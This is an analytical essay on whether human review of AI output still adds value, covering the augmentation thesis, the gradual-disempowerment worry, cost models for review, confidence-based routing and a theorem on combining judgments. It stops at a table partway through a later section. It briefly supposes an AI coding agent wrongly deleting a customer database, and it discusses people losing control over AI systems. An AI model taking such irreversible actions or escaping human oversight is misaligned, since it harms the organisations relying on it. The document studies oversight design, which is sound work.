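# Does human review still improve AI-produced work? The augmentation thesis and the disempowerment picture

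## What is the disagreement about?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct an AI system's output, or who can overturn it, before it takes effect. The case for having one is clear while the system makes mistakes that a competent person would catch, but much less clear once the system makes fewer mistakes than the person. People who study AI disagree about what that implies.

A biologist has an AI system analyse the data from an experiment. The system picks the statistical model, runs it and drafts the result, which her laboratory wants her to sign before it goes into a paper. On past analyses the system was right more often than she was, but this time she thinks it treats the outliers wrongly. She may be right, perhaps because an instrument was faulty in a way the data don't show. But if the system's record holds, it will be right more often than she is when they disagree.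 Unless she can tell her good objections from her bad ones, the paper will on average be better if she signs without changing anything, and it is then unclear what purpose her review serves.

One answer is that, whatever the signature does for quality, it also lets a person stop the result from going out, as long as the laboratory needs it. The biologist's case thus raises a performance question (does review improve the work?) and a power question (do people keep control over what is done?), which people arguing about human reviewers often treat as one. Even if the laboratory found that her corrections made its papers slightly worse, it would still have to decide whether a person or the system should have the final say.

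### The augmentation thesis

The augmentation thesis is the claim that AI will mainly make people more productive, and that people with AI will continue to outperform AI alone. The idea predates any machine that could have tested it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported from a log of his own working hours that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He wanted computers to do this preparatory work. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered.

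Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He guessed that this period would last fifteen years, but added that it might be ten or five hundred.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and working methods. He listed improvements such as quicker understanding, better solutions, and solutions where the person had previously found none. Every item on the list compares a person with the same person before the improvement. The definition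 does not include how well the machine would do by itself, which matters a good deal for how researchers later measured success.

The standard example of the thesis comes from chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled his 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue and discussed the idea of humans and machines playing as partners. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov explained, in a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, that "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This is the most hopeful version of the thesis, because the person needs to be good at working with the machine but not very good at the task itself.

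In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of this literature, Tong (2026) singles out the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman among recent proponents of the augmentation thesis. Shneiderman wants systems that combine high automation with high human control. He treats the two as separate scales, whereas designers have long assumed that more automation means less control. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation while the photographer still decides on the picture. He wants designers to build "supertools" and stop describing AI as a teammate. His version of the thesis depends more on people keeping control than on people with AI outperforming AI alone. If he is right about the two scales, people need not lose control merely because machines do more.

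### The disempowerment picture

The disempowerment picture is the claim that people will lose influence over work and institutions as AI becomes the more competitive way to do what they did. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) give an early version in *Cyborg Periods*, an essay from the ACS research group. They expect AI to overtake humans one field at a time rather than at a single moment, and in each field the human contribution may eventually become "negligible to negative". They warn that once AI systems are clearly more powerful, it may be too late to change course. This seems true to them in general, but they say that whether it holds for a given field probably depends on which other fields changed first. For example, control over research matters differently if AI already dominates persuasion.

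Kulveit later developed the worry with other colleagues under the name gradual disempowerment. They argue that competition could push people out of the economy, culture and government in small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

*Cyborg Periods* is compatible with the augmentation thesis in the near term. It argues that people working with AI will be more powerful than people have ever been, and that the period when such teams lead is therefore the time to settle how things go afterwards. Licklider would have agreed about this interim period. The dispute is over how long it lasts and what state people are in when it ends.

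### Setting goals, working alongside, reviewing

Some of the disagreement comes from people picturing different jobs for the human. The biologist sets goals when she decides which experiment to run and what she wants to learn from it. She works alongside the system when she tells it about the instrument's history, tries a model of her own and hands over the parts it does better. She reviews when she approves, corrects or rejects a finished analysis.

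Licklider had people set the goals and do the evaluation, though he qualified the goal-setting with "at least in the early years". Kasparov's two amateurs worked alongside their computers, coaching them to look deeper into particular positions. Neither arrangement much resembles a person receiving a complete piece of work and having to approve or reject it. Licklider had a lower category for systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not, in which "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", and he refused to call that symbiosis. A reviewer whom a firm keeps only until the system becomes reliable enough is in much the same position.

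In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) similarly distinguishes agency (deciding what to do) from judgment (choosing methods and assessing quality during the work). He thinks the value of human judgment is falling fast, while human agency still matters most for now. On his account, someone making a video with AI should choose the subject and may soon do best to leave the rest to the AI.

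Experiments have tested some of these jobs much more than others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to reviewing. Only three experiments fixed in advance which sub-tasks went to the person and which to the AI. A poor average result in data like these is therefore little evidence about people who choose the question, because the experiments mostly studied people who second-guess a machine's answer.

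### Four positions

Put the performance question and the power question together and four positions come out.

The first view is that human review improves AI-produced work and will continue to do so. Kasparov's formula and Shneiderman's programme both suggest this. People who hold this view have little reason to separate performance from power, because an organisation that wants the best work will keep people involved out of self-interest.

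Nielsen comes close to saying that human review is useless and that ending it would do no harm. He writes that the human-in-the-loop paradigm "must die or be drastically reduced", because people add error, delay and cost in analytical tasks where AI is already better. People would move up to choosing goals and managing long projects, so he does not see this as a surrender. He stops short of rejecting review entirely, because he thinks creative work still gains from collaboration and exceptional people will keep contributing after average professionals have stopped. He also grants that it will be critical for the AI's values to match ours once people step back completely.

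Kulveit and Hadshar share much of Nielsen's forecast but fear the outcome he welcomes. They expect human review to become useless and think its end is dangerous. They and Nielsen mainly disagree about whether people can still set goals for AI without reviewing its work. A film producer who never watches the film has still decided which film to make. But a person who cannot judge the result cannot tell whether the system pursued her goal or something that only resembles it, so she seems to have little agency.

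The remaining position is that review no longer improves the work but has to stay for the sake of control. The biologist's laboratory might accept slightly worse papers to keep a human veto. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for this, noting that full automation is sometimes ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI does not align with human values. But a veto is worth keeping only if the person who holds it has some idea when to use it. Nielsen expects some people to stay in the loop for accountability and public comfort, but warns that such a person may be a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

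### Better than what?

Even the answer to the performance question depends on which comparison is used. If the person alone scores *H*, the AI alone scores *A* and the two together score *T*, then augmentation, as researchers measure it, means that *T* is greater than *H*, and synergy means that *T* is greater than both *H* and *A*.

An experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows how far apart these can be. Participants judged whether a review was genuine after seeing an AI prediction. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The combination was therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The same thing happens whenever *T* lies between *H* and *A*, and there is more room for *T* to fall between them as the AI's lead over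 the person grows.

The right baseline depends on the alternative. If a law requires a human decision, the only choice is whether that person uses AI, so augmentation is what matters. The 14 points are irrelevant if the website is free to let the AI decide.

The averages show the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues report them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. In their 2024 analysis, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. A larger successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and finds a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35 on the same two comparisons.

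Only 171 of those 1,955 comparisons, about one in eleven, include a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show augmentation but not synergy, so counting favourable studies gives an overly optimistic picture. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the low number also weakens the negative figure, because experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. They think better ways of dividing the work could still produce synergy, and they do not conclude that people should withdraw. This makes them guarded supporters of the augmentation thesis.

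*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of the problem. AI agents searched and screened the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They are in roughly the same position as the biologist, since they must take responsibility for the AI's work on 420 papers.

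### Three periods and a thousand dollars

Synergy describes a team's performance on a task. Kulveit and Hadshar apply the idea to whole fields over time. A field is in its cyborg period while people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. A human period comes before it, and an AI period may follow. Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period or pass through it very quickly.

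The usual objection to the idea of an AI period is that adding a person cannot make things worse, because the person can always defer to the machine. One reply, in *All of Tomáš Gavenčiak's Comments + Replies*, is that this holds only in a very idealised case. If the person's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9 per cent of the time, using it well would mean picking out the other 0.1 per cent, and there may be no reliable way to do so.

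Gavenčiak then proposes a test in which we divide a project's $1,000 budget between people and AI to get the best result, and see how much goes to each.

| Period | Who does best | Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, 2023 | Best use of the 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People, clearly | Research on AI alignment, high-level organisational decisions | All on people |
| Cyborg | People with AI | Visual art, programming, trading | Some on each, even if either price changed tenfold |
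| AI | AI, with or without people | Chess, Go, shogi | All on AI |

In the AI period, moving even one dollar of spending from AI to people makes the result worse, either because people provide less capacity per dollar or because their input adds noise.

A reviewer faces a harder test under a fixed budget than in a synergy experiment, which doesn't account for her pay. She has to improve the work more than spending her pay on additional AI work would. Nielsen imagines an AI that reaches 95 per cent accuracy immediately and at almost no cost, and a team that reaches 96 per cent after thirty minutes of expensive labour. The team has synergy, but he expects the organisation to automate anyway.

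Real fields will not switch over as cleanly as chess did, and Gavenčiak suggests tracking the split of spending in quantitative trading, coding and advertising to see how far each has moved. He is unsure whether a field belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period if AI does all the work better and does it faithfully, but people are still valuable because they tell it what they want.

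## When does a review step gain more than it costs?

Review helps when the reviewer catches and fixes a flaw. It does harm when she spoils sound work, and it takes her time either way. The average value of reviewing one output is the average benefit from fixes minus the average harm and the value of her time.

Let *e* be the share of the AI system's outputs that contain a flaw. The reviewer has a detection rate *d*, the share of flawed outputs that she catches and puts right, and a false rejection rate *f*, the share of sound outputs that she wrongly rejects or makes worse. *L* is the loss when a flaw gets through, *M* is the loss when she spoils sound work, and *c* is the cost of her time and the delay. Then the value of a review is

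*V* = *e* · *d* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *M* − *c*

The first term is what she saves by fixing flaws, and the second is what she loses by damaging sound work. Setting *V* to zero and solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate:

break-even *e* = (*f* · *M* + *c*) / (*d* · *L* + *f* · *M*)

Review is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is higher than *c* / (*d* · *L*). If *c* is greater than *d* · *L*, a review costs more than it would save even if every output were flawed.

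Factories have long used a simpler rule of this kind. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", under which the cheapest policy is to inspect either every incoming part or none. The choice depends on the share of defective parts, the cost of inspecting one and the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. The formula above reduces to a similar rule if the reviewer catches every flaw and never spoils correct work, since the break-even rate is then *c* / *L*. But a person reviewing a statistical analysis misses some flaws and spoils some correct work, and both mistakes raise the break-even rate.

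Suppose, purely for illustration, that the biologist who reviews her AI system's analyses fixes 60 per cent of the flawed ones and spoils 5 per cent of the sound ones. Suppose also that a missed flaw costs her laboratory 1,000 dollars, a spoiled analysis costs 200 and each review costs 20. The break-even error rate is then (10 + 20) / (600 + 10), or about 4.9 per cent. The table shows how this rate changes when only one assumption changes, except in the last row, which shows a perfect reviewer.

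| Assumption | Break-even error rate | Value of a review at 10% errors | Value of a review at 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.9% | +31 | −17.8 |
| Her time is free (*c* = 0) | 1.6% | +51 | +2.2 |
| She catches half as many flaws (*d* = 0.3) | 9.7% | +1 | −23.8 |
| A missed flaw costs 100,000 | 0.05% | +5,971 | +1,170.2 |
| She catches every flaw and spoils nothing | 2.0% | +80 | 0 |

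The second row is the most surprising, because it shows that review makes things worse once the error rate is below about 1.6 per cent, even if her time costs nothing. Almost everything she reviews is then sound, so she has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. A laboratory that keeps the review step because "it can't hurt" is assuming that *f* is zero.

The laboratory can use the same numbers to work out the most it should pay for a review. At a 2 per cent error rate, a review is worth 2.20 dollars before counting her time, so it is worthwhile only if it is very quick. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) solves for a break-even review cost in a similar way, with the reviewer's sensitivity as one of the inputs. It also counts audits of automated decisions as human work, which is easy to forget when estimating what automation saves.

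Reviewing professional work is often slow. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to compare AI systems with experts. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If people review every output at that pace, the process can be at most 3.7 times as fast as an unaided expert, even if the AI responds instantly.

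### What changes as the AI improves

If nothing else changes, a better system lowers *e* and eventually makes review a waste. But the other quantities are unlikely to stay still.

People give more capable systems larger tasks, which can raise *L*. If *L* rises to 10,000 in the biologist's case while *M* and *c* stay the same, the break-even rate falls to 0.5 per cent, and a system with a 2 per cent error rate becomes worth reviewing. But this depends on *L* growing faster than *M* and *c*. If the losses and the reviewer's time all grow tenfold, the break-even rate remains 4.9 per cent.

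AI research is one field where *L* could grow quickly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that a flaw in AI-produced research can end up in a trained model. If anyone notices the flaw, the developer then has to retrain the model to remove it.

Larger outputs are also harder to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines how reliable an AI-generated document is after it passes a partial audit, when the document grows but the inspection budget stays fixed. Suppose each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and a reviewer checks 20 claims and finds no mistakes. If the document has 50 claims, there is a 74 per cent chance that the other 30 are all true. If it has 500, the chance that the other 480 are all true is below 1 per cent. The same amount of checking therefore gives much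 less assurance about the longer document.

The detection rate may also fall because a better system's remaining flaws may be subtler, and because people tend to miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. Lijo adds that the rate can fall without any human weakness, because a sensible reviewer spends less time checking when the system improves.

In his model, a reviewer looks for a flaw that may or may not be there, and the chance that she has not yet found it falls exponentially with time. In one example, finding a flaw takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. If 10 per cent of drafts are flawed, she minimises total time by checking each draft for about 12 minutes, and will catch 92 per cent of the flaws. If only 1 per cent are flawed, she should check each for less than a minute and will catch about 15 per cent.

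In both cases about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with a flaw, so making the AI ten times more reliable saves her time but doesn't improve quality. Quality improves again only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85 per cent, and she should then stop checking. Until then, making flaws easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer does. If she could find a flaw in half the time, half as many flawed drafts would go out.

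The exact result depends on the exponential curve. Lijo finds that under other curves, the share of flaws that get through varies with the AI's error rate. The model also ignores the possibility that the reviewer spoils sound drafts, so it favours review more than the formula above does. Still, it shows that *d* and *c* are linked, so an organisation can't cut review time and assume that the detection rate will stay the same.

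AI progress alone therefore doesn't determine whether *V* is positive. With a 2 per cent error rate and *L* at 10,000, the biologist's review is worth about 90 dollars if she still catches 60 per cent of flaws, but nothing if she catches 15 per cent.

### Reviewing only some of the work

Reviewing only some outputs can make sense when the person choosing what to review can tell which ones are more likely to be flawed or would do more damage. If all outputs look alike to that person, Deming's rule suggests reviewing either everything or nothing.

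Suppose the laboratory produces 1,000 analyses, 20 of them flawed, and the other numbers stay as they were at the start. Reviewing all 1,000 loses $17,800. Reviewing 100 at random loses a tenth as much, $1,780, because a random sample contains, on average, the same share of flaws as the whole.

Now suppose the AI system flags 100 analyses it is unsure about, and 12 of the 20 flaws are among them. Reviewing them saves 12 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 7,200 dollars. The biologist spoils some of the 88 sound ones at an expected cost of 880 dollars, and her time costs 2,000. The laboratory therefore gains 4,320 dollars by reviewing a tenth of the work, whereas reviewing all of it would have lost a lot of money. The flag doesn't have to be very accurate, because review breaks even when about 5 of the 100 flagged analyses are flawed, two and a half times the average rate.

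The system's stated confidence is an obvious basis for choosing which cases to review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) considers a model that estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Review is most valuable when the estimate is 50 per cent, and its value shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. Choosing cases this way only works if the model is less certain when it is wrong.

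In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much this varies between systems. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), is for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a given level of reliability. They tested it with 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

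GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, about 54 per cent of the verdicts it sent for review were wrong, against 16 per cent of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked for it sent every case to a person. Across the 16 systems, a system's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its confidence picked out its errors, so an organisation can't infer the second from the first.

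When reviewers check only flagged cases, they miss errors in the rest, including eight flawed analyses in the laboratory example. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. If the AI flags 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the payment-error target. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raises the number to 25. Even if the AI flags every error it could detect, the numbers are 21 and 27, because it can't detect some kinds of error. These results come from a simulation with assumed detection and correction rates, but they are a good reason to keep some review that doesn't depend on the AI's flags.

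Reviewing a random sample loses money on average in the laboratory example, but it lets the laboratory check whether the error rate is still 2 per cent. If the rate rose to 10 per cent unnoticed, the laboratory would forgo about 31,000 dollars for every 1,000 analyses it failed to review. Losing 1,780 dollars on a sample looks like reasonable insurance against that.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate sample sizes for audits that test whether researchers understand the AI-produced work they are responsible for. If 25 per cent of projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90. The same calculation works for flaws in outputs, but an imperfect reviewer needs a larger sample. A reviewer who detects 60 per cent of flaws would have to check 152 outputs rather than 90. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose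 most cases by risk, but they want some chosen at random to track trends, because a rising failure rate among hand-picked cases may only mean that the auditors have become better at picking.

The remaining option is to review only steps that are hard to undo. An AI coding agent might edit files in a test environment hundreds of times and then delete a customer database once. Someone can reverse a bad edit later, so *L* is small, whereas a wrongly deleted database might cost 100,000 dollars. With the biologist's other numbers, it would be worth having a person approve the deletion even if the agent got it wrong only once in a thousand times. The evaluation platform on which Chatrath and colleagues built READY already lets a developer require approval only for selected actions.

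Reviewing only the irreversible steps is probably the easiest kind of selective review to defend, because it doesn't depend on the AI knowing when it is wrong. But someone has to know in advance which steps are irreversible. An edit to training code looks easy to undo, but it no longer is once someone has trained an expensive model with it. The person approving the last step may also be unable to see a mistake the agent made much earlier.

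### Measuring the reviewer

All of this depends on *e*, *d* and *f*, which organisations often guess. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows how misleading a natural guess can be. A language model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 786 right. Two other models then reviewed its answers. Each reviewer got 803 questions right when working alone, so they seemed equally good and slightly better than the model they were checking.

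They performed very differently as reviewers. One corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which left 762 right. The other corrected 93 and spoiled only 66, which left 813 right. Their detection rates were similar, at 46 and 43 per cent, but their false rejection rates were 15.5 and 8.4 per cent. If a repair and a spoiled answer count equally and the effort of reviewing is ignored, the first reviewer helps only when more than about 25 per cent of the original answers are wrong, and the second when more than about 16 per cent are. The actual figure was 21.4 per cent, so only the second reviewer helped. These were AI reviewers, so the result is weak evidence of how often people spoil good work, but it shows that a reviewer's own skill at the task is a poor substitute for measuring how many of other people's answers she corrects and spoils.

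Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that companies routinely record whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was already right or passed an unclear case to someone else. This is difficult because somebody has to find out what the right answer was.

To find out whether review helps, the laboratory only needs to establish the truth about the analyses that the biologist changed, because a reviewer who leaves an output alone neither improves nor damages it. Checking the changed analyses gives the number she repaired and the number she spoiled, which, with *L*, *M* and *c*, is enough to calculate the total value of her reviews. It does not show how many flaws she missed. Bui and Mai give an example from 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two procedures gave different answers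 on five reports, and checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examines an AI system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. If we treat disagreements as errors and apply the biologist's threshold of 4.9 per cent, we would review everything based on the average, even though some categories would need no review.

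Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong error rate. He had an AI model review short financial briefs, and told it that each check took up 3 minutes and each missed error 10 hours. In one comparison, 30 per cent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it made no checks on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5 per cent of the final briefs contained an error. The reviewer still corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed one, so it missed errors because it checked less, and its ability to recognise them had not changed.

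READY is a serious attempt to build these measurements into the decision to use an AI system. It treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or, failing that, to state as an assumption. No clinician reviewed the cases in its own clinical study, which instead assumed that review would produce the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The figures of 39.2 and 29.6 per cent both depend on this assumption. It also means that no system in the study could exceed 90 per cent reliability, however much review it received.

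They therefore calculate how good the reviewers would have to be for each system to meet the target. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if review gave the right answer 67.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89 per cent, which leaves almost no room for the assumption to be wrong. On the rough estimate above, 54 per cent of the cases that Sonnet 5 sent for review were wrong when they arrived. A reviewer with the biologist's rates (*d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05) would end up with the right answer on about 76 per cent of those cases, which is good enough for Sonnet 5 but well below 90 per cent. Her detection rate might also be lower than usual, since these are the cases the system found difficult. An organisation that wants to use READY should measure its reviewers on the cases they will actually receive.

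Dropping review also requires evidence. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how much. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below a given threshold, one has to check about three divided by that threshold outputs and find no errors. The biologist's threshold of 4.9 per cent requires about 60 analyses. If a missed flaw costs 100,000 dollars and the threshold is 0.05 per cent, about 6,000 are needed. The outputs have to come from the same kind of task, and whoever checks them has to be good enough to notice the flaws.

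## Can a weaker judge improve on a stronger one?

If the biologist always accepts her AI system's answer, she can't do worse than the system, but she only adds a delay. To improve on the system, she has to overrule it sometimes, and being free to accept its answer doesn't help her judge when to overrule it.

In Gavenčiak's 99.9 per cent case, her answer is better than the system's in only 10 out of 10,000 decisions. Suppose she overrules the system in 9 of those 10, but also in 1 per cent of the other 9,990. She then improves 9 decisions and makes about 100 worse, even though she accepts the system's answer almost 99 per cent of the time. If every change matters equally, she improves the overall result only if she overrules the system in fewer than about 0.09 per cent of those other decisions.

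### Following whoever is more confident

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule for siding with the more confident party is safe, even if both parties know exactly how reliable their own judgments are.

In the setup, each party looks at a case and gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, such as whether an analysis contains a flaw. Both parties are calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in 70 per cent of the cases to which a party gives a 70 per cent probability. A party working alone answers yes if its probability is above 50 per cent and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that uses only the two parties' probabilities to answer yes or no, for example by following the more confident party or averaging the probabilities.

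Peng and colleagues call a strategy *reliable* if, on every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party, which is a low bar. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except possibly when another party is completely certain, at 0 or 100 per cent. (If the favoured party is at exactly 50 per cent, the strategy must give a fixed answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. This means that any rule that sometimes sides with the biologist and sometimes with the system, when neither is completely certain, will do worse than both of them on some set of cases.

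Here is an invented example with 200 analyses. Half of the analyses in each row contain a flaw.

| Analyses | Biologist | AI system | Following the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% sure, right | 90% sure, right | Right |
| 50 | 60% sure, right | 60% sure, right | Right |
| 40 | 60% sure, wrong | 60% sure, wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | 90% sure, wrong | 60% sure, right | Wrong |
| 10 | 60% sure, right | 90% sure, wrong | Wrong |

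Both parties are calibrated. Each is right on 90 of the 100 analyses where it is 90 per cent sure, and on 60 of the 100 where it is 60 per cent sure. Alone, each gets 150 of the 200 right, but following the more confident party gets only 140. Averaging the probabilities also gets 140, because the average always favours the more confident party's answer. The two disagree on 20 analyses, and the more confident party is wrong on all of them. This can happen with calibrated parties because calibration describes a party's accuracy over all cases, while the result of following the more confident party depends on its accuracy when the two disagree.

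The proof constructs a case like this, where the strategy fails, for any strategy. If a strategy doesn't always follow the biologist, it must go against her at some pair of probabilities. Suppose she gives a 60 per cent chance of a flaw, the system gives 30 per cent, and the strategy answers "no flaw".

Peng and colleagues construct cases in which that answer is wrong every time this pair comes up. With these numbers, 12 analyses are enough, 3 flawed and 9 sound. The biologist can't tell the 3 flawed ones from 2 of the sound ones, so 60 per cent is the correct probability of a flaw for all five. The system can't tell the 3 flawed ones from the other 7 sound ones, so 30 per cent is correct for those ten. Each party recognises the remaining sound analyses with certainty. The biologist gets 10 right and the system gets 9. The strategy misses all 3 flawed analyses, so it gets at most 9 right,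 which is worse than the biologist and no better than the system.

If the strategy doesn't always follow the system either, the same method produces a second set on which the strategy is worse than the system and no better than the biologist. Over the two sets together, the strategy is worse than both the system and the biologist. The only way to avoid this is to always follow the same one.

The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, so it doesn't show that following the more confident party usually fails. It applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues note that averaging would meet their standard if the score were the squared error of the probabilities, and that the theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow reliably gives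 an average accuracy halfway between the two parties, so it never beats the better one.

A real reviewer also has more information than two probabilities. The biologist can read the analysis, rerun it and find out why the system dropped a data point. The theorem doesn't cast doubt on the value of these checks, but it does suggest that showing her only the system's answer and a confidence score won't reliably lead to good decisions.

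### Overruling only obvious errors

The exception for certainty suggests a modest job for a reviewer. The laboratory could accept the system's answer unless the biologist is certain that it is wrong. If she is never wrong when she is certain, this arrangement can't do worse than the system alone.

Being 95 per cent sure of her answer is not enough for a reviewer to overrule a stronger system. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure on each of 1,000 analyses and, being calibrated, is wrong on about 50. The system is right on 990, and its 10 mistakes are all on analyses that she got right. They disagree on about 60 analyses, and she is right on 10 of those. Once she learns that the system disagrees with her, her confidence should therefore drop from 95 per cent to about 17 per cent.

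A reviewer who was never wrong when she felt certain would avoid this problem, but people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. If the biologist feels certain about 1,000 analyses and is wrong on five of them, while the system is wrong on one of the others, overruling it whenever they disagree spoils five correct answers and fixes one. She therefore needs a stricter standard for calling an error "obvious" as the system improves. She can still safely overrule it when she can point to something that settles the matter, such as a patient's age entered as 400.

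This job can disappear quickly. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment by the writer Gwern on the board game Go. Gwern allows that champions such as Lee Sedol might once have helped DeepMind's program by spotting its "delusions", one of which led it to lose a game to Lee. Gwern thinks this period lasted a year at best, after which the program was so far ahead that a human partner would have been a liability.

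### A record of who is right when

If the laboratory had checked who was right in earlier disagreements between the biologist and the system, it would have found that it was the less confident party. Following that party when the two disagree would get 160 of the 200 analyses in the table right, more than either gets alone. Peng and colleagues explain the success of several established methods for combining predictions similarly, since those methods learn from past results whom to trust and when.

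Confidence scores often substitute for such a record, both in choosing what to review and in choosing whose answer to use. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a system that calibrates the person's and the AI's confidence, then uses thresholds to choose between their answers on each item. This can work, but a case that is hard for the AI may be at least as hard for the person. Somebody has to compare their accuracy on those cases before assuming that handing them to the person helps.

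The comparison can be expensive. Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many possible experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn how good the forecasts were. Models also keep changing, so a record of last year's disagreements may describe a system the laboratory no longer uses.

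Even a reviewer with a good record may not keep her role for long, because the laboratory can use that record to improve the system. If the biologist has usually been right about outliers from one instrument, the laboratory can give the system a rule for handling them or train it on her corrections. This may work even for knowledge that she can't put into words. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans (2023)* describes a person who gives the correct answer in every case she sees but can't state the pattern behind her answers. A computer that observes enough of her answers can learn the pattern, then use it to answer abstract questions that she would get wrong.

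### Being better at part of the work

A person who is worse than an algorithm on average may still be better at some kinds of cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide a task into "regimes". Within each regime, the person and the algorithm each have a constant average loss (a measure of error).

In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients are of two equally common types. The doctors give their own judgment a weight of 25 per cent for type 1 and 75 per cent for type 2, so they rely more on themselves where they are better. The table compares two ways the same average losses could arise.

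| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences:** type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences:** type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

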